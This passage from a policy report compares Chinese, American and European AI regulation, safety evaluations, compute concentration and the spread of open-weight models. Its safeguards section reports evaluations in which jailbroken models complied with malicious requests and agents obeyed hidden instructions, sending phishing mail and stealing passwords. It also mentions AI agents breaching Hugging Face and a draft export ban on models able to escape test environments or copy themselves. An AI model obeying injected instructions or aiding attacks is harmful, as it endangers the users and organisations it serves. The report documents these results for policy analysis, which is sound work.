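Companies have also made safety promises. Zhipu, now Z.ai, made the same commitments as Mistral in Seoul in May 2024. That December, 17 Chinese developers, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed domestic commitments on testing and transparency. Singer saw this as a surprising agreement between American and Chinese companies. China Media Project is more sceptical, arguing that the Communist Party's political goals limit what Chinese companies and scientists can do. There are no penalties for breaking these promises, and DeepSeek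 still received a failing grade in the Future of Life Institute's index in 2026.

Before publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, Moonshot removed material related to hacking from the model's training. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for a version without the changes, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. It therefore failed twice as often, but it was still better at hacking than its predecessor. Moonshot aims only to avoid publishing weights that would advance the world's hacking frontier, so while American models are ahead, it can still publish models that are considerably better at hacking.

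### New law in 2026

Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argued that the CAC had avoided new binding laws after 2023 and worked through the standards committee TC260 instead. That became less accurate in January 2026, when a revised Cybersecurity Law took effect with a clause supporting AI research and computing power as well as ethics rules and risk monitoring.

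In May the CAC, the planning commission and the industry ministry issued a policy on AI agents. It names loss of control during operation as a risk and requires developers to get better at detecting, stopping and reversing improper behaviour. The government has also begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents, which Brian Tse, Concordia AI's founder, expects to be the first in the world.

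Other changes concern everyday harms. Rules that took effect in July cover chatbots that imitate people and ban AI partners for minors. That month, according to the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree, the CAC reported that a campaign against abuses had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal information. The planning commission also wanted to speed up work on a general AI law.

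The change that could most affect language models is a draft export control of 16 October. Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* explains that it would ban exports of AI that is very good at cyberattacks, escaping from test environments or copying itself. Developers would need a licence to export the core technology of a frontier model, including its weights. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) gives three alternative thresholds: 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, two trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten on some measure.

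The commerce ministry said the draft export curbs were needed to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). ChinaTalk interprets the controls on frontier models as mainly a way to protect intellectual property. The thresholds support this interpretation, because a harmless model could need a licence just for being large or popular. Safety more easily explains the ban on hacking tools.

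### How well do the safeguards work?

The most widely cited test comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. Under a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, while the American models complied with 8 percent. CAISI also hid malicious instructions in the material that agents had to work with. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents based on the American models, and some sent phishing emails or stole passwords in the simulation.

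In its later evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI reported that R1-0528 was also the most heavily censored Chinese model it had tested. DeepSeek's model thus censored political content but was easy to misuse for crime, which is roughly what the Chinese approval process rewards.

CAISI has an interest in such results. The government's AI plan told it to study "adversary" AI, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced the findings as proof that American AI dominates and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. His department also runs the chip controls against China. But the state-affiliated Chinese think tank, which had no reason to favour the United States, reached a similar conclusion in its own tests, finding that most coding models lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. Openness alone probably does not explain the gap CAISI found, because the American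 models included gpt-oss, which also has open weights.

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro (2026) also gives reason to trust CAISI's methods. It put the model about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of about two months. CAISI had chosen its tests in advance and reproduced one of DeepSeek's results to check its own set-up. It also found V4 cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests, a result Lutnick would not have wanted to advertise. The evaluation covered ability and cost, not safeguards.

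In July 2026 CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, days before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. In the first, models tried to exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. In the second, they tried to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The exact scores in the table come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

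| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on browser flaws | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Flaws that gave full control | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so this result shows a danger mainly to small, poorly protected organisations. The institutes also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either kind of attack. To measure the American models' full ability, the institutes had switched off their safeguards, which are on in the public versions. The numbers therefore compare the models' skill, not their safeguards.

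### What open weights mean for safeguards

A company that sells access to a model can watch for abuse, block a customer and repair a filter for everyone at once. It can do none of this when other people run the weights on their own machines. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of Concordia AI and Z.ai, notes that many existing safety procedures depend on this kind of control. It therefore recommends that developers of open-weight models act at lower levels of dangerous ability than developers of closed models.

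Users can also damage safeguards by accident, because further training on harmless data sometimes makes a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. A flaw in a popular model spreads to the products that other developers build on it, and nobody can force those developers to install a fix. Labels that mark text or images as AI-made are also easy to remove.

Few criminals have the machines and skills to run and retrain the largest models, which offers some protection. Open weights also help defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the platform used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack because more restricted American models were less useful. Z.ai has a commercial interest in arguing that open weights help defenders, but this example supports the argument.

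The Interim Measures do not mention publishing model weights, and they protect only the public in mainland China. A chatbot in Beijing has to pass the CAC's tests, but someone abroad can download the underlying model and remove any safeguards it has. Before the commerce ministry proposed its export controls, Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* argued that the Chinese government could have limited releases of weights and evidently was not worried enough to do so.

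The October draft could change this, but it exempts technology that is already public and offers automatic licences for open-source exports. DeepSeek and MiniMax completed the interim registration within a week, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026). Moonshot still published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is well above the proposed limit of two trillion parameters. So far, officials seem more interested in recording technology exports than in blocking them.

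### Looser or stricter than its rivals?

China regulated early. The law firm Han Kun traces the system to rules on recommendation algorithms from March 2022 and on synthetic media from January 2023. The Interim Measures took effect almost two years before the EU's duties for general-purpose models. The CAC also kept chatbots from the public during the months when Chinese companies were most anxious about ChatGPT, so speed was not the government's only concern.

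But China was strict mainly about content. A developer needs permission to offer a chatbot whose output might embarrass the Communist Party. EU law requires the makers of the most powerful models to test for severe risks and reduce them. China has no binding equivalent for models in general, although its planned standard for agents may come close.

Competition probably explains part of the softening of the rules in 2023 and part of the tolerance for open weights, which bring Chinese companies users abroad. There is no public evidence that a Chinese developer cut a safety test short because a rival was about to release a model, and no official has said that China held back rules on severe harm to keep up.

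Rivalry can also be a reason for more protection. In September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could threaten China's critical infrastructure, and he called for stronger AI security. This concern gives the government much more reason to defend Chinese networks than to protect people abroad from the misuse of Chinese models.

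## Has the competition spread AI capability or concentrated it?

More people and companies can use a good language model now than in 2023, largely because Chinese companies let anyone download theirs. The computing power needed to make such models has since become more concentrated in the United States. Public programmes in France and Germany have had little effect on either trend and depend heavily on chips from one American company, Nvidia.

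The table gives four measures, with figures from around 2023 and the newest ones.

| Measure | Around 2023 | Newest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Notable AI models | US 61, EU 21, China 15 | US 50, China 30, South Korea 5 (2025) |
| Share of the world's new AI computing power | US 60–63% a year | US 78% (first half of 2026) |
| Performance of the best open models | About half the score of GPT-3.5 Turbo | About three months behind the best closed models (December 2026) |
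| Models that other developers adapt | Llama about 40% | Qwen about 70%, Llama about 10% (March 2026) |

### Models by country

The American lead over China in "notable" AI models shrank from about four to one in 2023 to less than two to one in 2025, according to Stanford University's annual AI Index. South Korea came third in 2025 with five models, so no EU country seems to have had more. The index counts models from a list kept by Epoch AI, which includes a model if, for example, it set a record on a test, many researchers cited it or many people used it. The 2023 figures come from the index's 2024 edition, and La Nación's *Estados Unidos concentra la mayor cantidad de centros de datos* reports those for 2025.

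On Epoch AI's list, a small research model and a frontier model each count as one entry, and Epoch keeps adding older models. The German expert commission EFI used the list to count nine German and 250 American models for 2023 to 2025, The Decoder reports. Subtracting Stanford's figures for 2023 and 2025 from the 250 leaves 139 for 2024 alone, so EFI probably used a longer version of the list. This makes totals from different reports hard to compare, but EFI's ratio of 28 American models to one German model comes from a single count.

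### Computing power by country

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. In the yearly figures, reproduced in Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Chart of the Week*, the American share was 60 to 63 percent in each year from 2022 to 2024, then rose to 72 percent in 2025 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026.

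China's share of AI hardware depends on how it is measured. It received 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number, but they were slower than the American ones and supplied less than 10 percent of the computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also includes machines that Chinese companies use abroad, and estimates a total of about 2.8 million H100 equivalents. That would be 14 percent of the roughly 20 million worldwide in May 2026, a figure from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

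*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that many companies rent computers in other countries, so a chip's location does not show who uses it. Counting data centres is even less useful. Stanford's index lists 529 in Germany and 449 in China, but China has far more AI computing power.

### The Herfindahl index

Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squared shares:

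H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

If one country has everything, H is 1. If ten countries have equal shares, it is 0.1. Squaring makes large shares count for more. With Epoch AI's figures, the United States and China contribute

0.72² + 0.10² ≈ 0.53

The other 18 percent is spread over many countries. It adds almost nothing to the index if their shares are all small, and would add only 0.03 if one country had all of it. The index is therefore between 0.53 and 0.56, which means slightly more concentration than if two countries had half each. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's newsletter, gives 75 percent to the United States, 15 to China, and about 5 each to the EU and everyone else, for an index of 0.59.

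Concentration by country has risen. From 2022 to 2024, the index for new computing power was at most about 0.53 each year, even assuming that one other country received every chip that did not go to the United States. In the first half of 2026, it was at least about 0.61, because the American share was 78% and contributed 0.78² to the index.

The result is very different for companies and for stages of production.

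| Shares of | Largest shares | Herfindahl index |
|---|---|---|
| AI computing power, by owner | Five American companies, 71% together | At least 0.10 |
| AI computing power, by chip supplier | Nvidia, over 60% | At least 0.36 |
| AI computing power, by country | US 72%, China 10% | 0.53 to 0.56 |
| The most advanced chips, by manufacturer | TSMC, about 90% | At least 0.81 |

The five owners are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Their combined share rose from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The figure of 0.10 is the lowest possible value, which occurs if the five have equal shares. The Nvidia figure comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

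No single company controls close to 72 percent of the world's AI computing power, and American companies compete hard with each other. But the US government can give orders to all of them, as it did to Anthropic in June 2026. The index by country therefore matters most to a foreign government worried about being cut off, while the index by owner is more useful to a customer worried about prices.

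### How far behind are the other countries' models?

In 2023 the best open models were far behind the best closed models. SemiAnalysis combined four tests into one score, and Meta's Llama 2 got 39.9 while OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo got 75.7. OpenAI already had a stronger model, GPT-4.

Raschka measures the gap in days. For each open model, he looks for the first public closed model that reached the same score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts results from many tests on one scale. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when the company published its weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

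Other methods give longer gaps:

| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 3 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task a model can complete | 4.4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, summer 2026 | Chinese open models and closed frontier models | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

Tom's Hardware reports the figure from Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser and a campaigner for open models. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* gives the British institute's estimate of six to ten months for most of 2025. The last figure is from Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026).

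The estimated gap also depends on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months where the questions were public and eight to ten months where they were secret. Developers can prepare a model for public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the shorter estimates may understate the gap. All these comparisons also leave out models that American companies have built but not released.

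Whether the gap has kept shrinking since 2024 is less clear. On Raschka's scale, Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in July 2024, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025 and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in mid-2026. By Raschka's dates, Llama 3.1 had caught up with OpenAI's GPT-4o, but SemiAnalysis thinks no open model did so until DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024.

China's progress is easier to see. *US vs China*, a web page that collects figures from Stanford's index, puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in early 2023 and 2.7 points in March 2026. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the first is a range and the second is a single number that relies on Arena, a site where users vote on models' answers. Still, a measurement problem could hardly explain such a large change.

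Raschka doesn't estimate how far Mistral's Large 4 trails closed models, but Kimi K3 allows a rough estimate. Kimi K3 was due out in late July and was 95 days behind at release, so a closed model had reached its level by about late April. In October, Large 4 scored 38 on Artificial Analysis' general index and Kimi K3 scored 44. If Raschka's scale ranks them in the same order, Large 4 was at least seven months behind in early December, which is consistent with Frandroid's estimate of 8 to 10.5 months.

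Mistral has since published the model's weights. The finished model scores 26 on a newer version of the index, one point more than the preview and 21 more than Mistral's Medium 3.5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Mistral*. Qubit's *Megérkezett a Le Chonk, vagyis a Dagi, az EU legjobb AI-modellje* (2026) reports that Pierre Stock, a Mistral vice-president, said the company had used two to three times less computing capacity than its Chinese competitors. If so, a shortage of chips explains part of the delay.

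Large 4 does better in cybersecurity, scoring 50 on Artificial Analysis' index for that field, against 56 for the best Chinese open model in the comparison, according to Tom's Hardware. It therefore probably trails closed models by a little more than the six to seven months that Epoch AI found for open models.

Germany's Soofi S is harder to compare with other models, because its published results come from its developers and their partners. According to Qubit, Meta's Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion parameters like Soofi S, is far weaker than Mistral's Large 4, so Soofi S is very likely further behind than Mistral. By July 2026 the German team was training a larger model, Soofi L.

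### Who uses the models?

Developers often adapt open models. In late 2023 about 40 percent of these adapted models were based on Meta's Llama. By March 2026 Llama's share was about 10 percent, and Alibaba's Qwen had about 70 percent, according to the newsletter Technically. People downloaded Qwen models 153.6 million times in February 2026, more than the next eight competitors combined. Downloads overstate the number of users, because one company may download the same model many times. Even so, the most popular family of open models is now Chinese, and it is more dominant than Llama was in 2023.

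Chinese open models also held seven of the top ten places on OpenRouter in August 2026, but that ranking counts only the text that models process for developers who buy through the marketplace. It leaves out the ChatGPT app and companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

Revenue shows almost the opposite pattern. Closed models accounted for 96 percent of spending on models at OpenRouter between May and September 2025, according to the Linux Foundation. That was a year before the August ranking, and the share may have fallen since. But Epoch AI found in October 2026 that China's six leading AI companies together earned only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic did. Customers use cheap open models for much routine work and pay much more for the best closed ones. Since revenue helps pay for the next model, the American companies are likely to keep their lead in spending.

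### What national projects still depend on

Nvidia's position is even stronger in running AI agents than in computing power overall. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports an Epoch AI estimate that by mid-2026 Nvidia's newest chips, the Blackwell family, supplied about half of the world's raw AI computing power but 73 percent of its capacity for running agents. Agents work with very long texts, so they need fast memory and fast connections between chips as well as fast arithmetic.

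European projects, including Mistral's Large 4, add to Nvidia's sales. Deutsche Telekom set aside about 130 Nvidia systems with more than 1,000 chips for SOOFI. The company's *European sovereignty* (2025) values the contract at "tens of millions". The German government's total grant for SOOFI is about €20 million, so much of it probably pays to use American hardware in Munich.

China has gone furthest in replacing Nvidia. *Sovereign AI in 2025* (Dale, 2025) cites one estimate that Huawei may have about 75 percent of the Chinese market. But Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory. Epoch AI also estimates that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025.

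Much of the money is foreign too. Dale found that almost all of the large European data centre projects he reviewed had some funding from outside the EU. The United Arab Emirates' investment fund MGX, for example, is backing a French site that will cost €30 billion to €50 billion. American and Korean investors own part of Mistral.

European developers also need American cloud companies to reach customers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had 65 percent of the world cloud market in 2024, and Mistral sells its models through Microsoft.

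France and Germany have each relied on one well-known company. If Aleph Alpha's merger with Cohere goes through, Germany will share its company with Canada. China has at least half a dozen serious developers, so the failure of one would matter much less.

### Do national models weaken the American companies?

Supporters of national models argue that each new developer gives customers another choice, which forces American companies to lower their prices or improve their terms. Chinese models are good evidence for this, because they are close enough to the frontier to replace American ones in many tasks and cost much less. Even Microsoft wanted Mistral as another supplier to strengthen its bargaining position with OpenAI and Anthropic.

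The evidence for French and German models is much weaker. When Ecosia left Mistral, it switched to Chinese models rather than American ones. Soofi S gives German manufacturers a useful tool for searching documents, though they could already download several others. A national model puts pressure on American companies only if customers who would otherwise buy from them find it good enough.

More European computing power would also change the balance less than its supporters might hope. EFI wants the EU to have 10 to 15 percent of the world's capacity within five years. Suppose the EU reached 15 percent and its gain of 10 points came entirely from the American share in MUFG's figures. The Herfindahl index would be

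0.65² + 0.15² + 0.15² + 0.05² = 0.47

instead of 0.59. This is a real improvement, but still about as concentrated as two countries with half each. It is also unlikely to happen. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* expects Europe to have only about 5 percent of the world's computing power in 2031.

### Does state support create new monopolies?

Critics of state support expect it to replace dominant foreign companies with a protected domestic one. A government that has invested in a company may give it contracts without a proper competition, and private investors may then avoid that company's rivals. The company will also spend much of the money on Nvidia chips.

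So far there is little sign that the competition has created monopolies. Mistral dominates French AI, but its customers can leave, as Ecosia did. Aleph Alpha is no longer an independent developer of general models, despite Germany's backing. In China, cities subsidised dozens of competing companies, and a price war followed. The danger of monopoly may grow if European governments become anchor customers, because a company with guaranteed public contracts has less reason to improve. Mistral's framework agreement with the French armed forces is the kind of contract to watch, since its price is secret.

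The critics are right about chips, although public money does not explain Nvidia's dominance. Germany's JUPITER supercomputer has only about 0.1 percent of the world's AI computing power as of May 2026. Each of the EU's planned gigafactories would have about 0.5 percent of that total, which will be much larger by the time they open. Sales to American cloud companies would keep Nvidia rich even if European governments bought nothing. But each of these projects ties its engineers and software more closely to Nvidia, which makes it harder to change supplier later. Nvidia also has an interest in such projects. When its chief executive, Jensen Huang, criticised Britain in June 2025 for having no AI infrastructure of its own, Dale called the criticism "somewhat self-serving", because that infrastructure would consist largely of Nvidia chips.

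China has deliberately made the opposite trade-off by restricting imports of Nvidia's H200, which creates a protected market for Huawei. Chinese developers become less exposed to US government orders but get slower chips, and they may end up just as dependent on one domestic supplier.

### Open weights and subsidies have different effects

A subsidy helps one developer make a model, while open weights let everyone else use it. Governments often support both at once, but either can exist without the other. Meta released Llama and DeepSeek released R1 with open weights, without a national programme paying for the models. Aleph Alpha had government support and kept its Luminous models proprietary. Llama and R1 spread much further than Luminous, so openness and quality seem to affect a model's spread more than public money does.

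Open weights also create competition among companies that never trained a model. Any firm with enough chips can host Kimi or Qwen and compete on price, as Ecosia's new supplier Melious does.

However, few users can run the largest open models themselves. The files for Kimi K3 are about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's suggested set-up uses at least 64 AI chips. On the index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on one server scores 10 points lower than the top model, and the best that fits on a single chip scores 23 points lower. A small company that wants the strongest open model will usually have to rent it from a data-centre operator, often one that uses Nvidia chips.

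Publishing a model's weights does not give others the ability to build the next model. Mozilla counted 16 notable open releases, and none included enough information about the training data to meet the official definition of open source. Thousands of start-ups and research groups had built on Meta's Llama before Meta released its new top model, Muse Spark, without publishing its weights in April 2026. Developers who now rely on Qwen would face the same problem if Alibaba stopped publishing its best models.

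A public project can share details of its work that private companies rarely disclose. The SOOFI team described its training data in unusual detail, and outsiders soon found that the data included reworded questions from GPQA, a science test the team had used to evaluate its model, Soofi S. The team removed GPQA from its results, which did not change the ranking, and now checks its data against test questions automatically, according to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026). Other developers can learn from that mistake and from the rest of the team's methods, even if they never use the model.

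EFI has proposed combining the two policies. A group of private European companies would develop an open model, and the EU and its member states would promise to buy services based on it for years. This would favour one group of developers, and they would probably still need Nvidia chips. But other companies could host the model too, so a public authority unhappy with the price or service could change supplier and keep using the same model.
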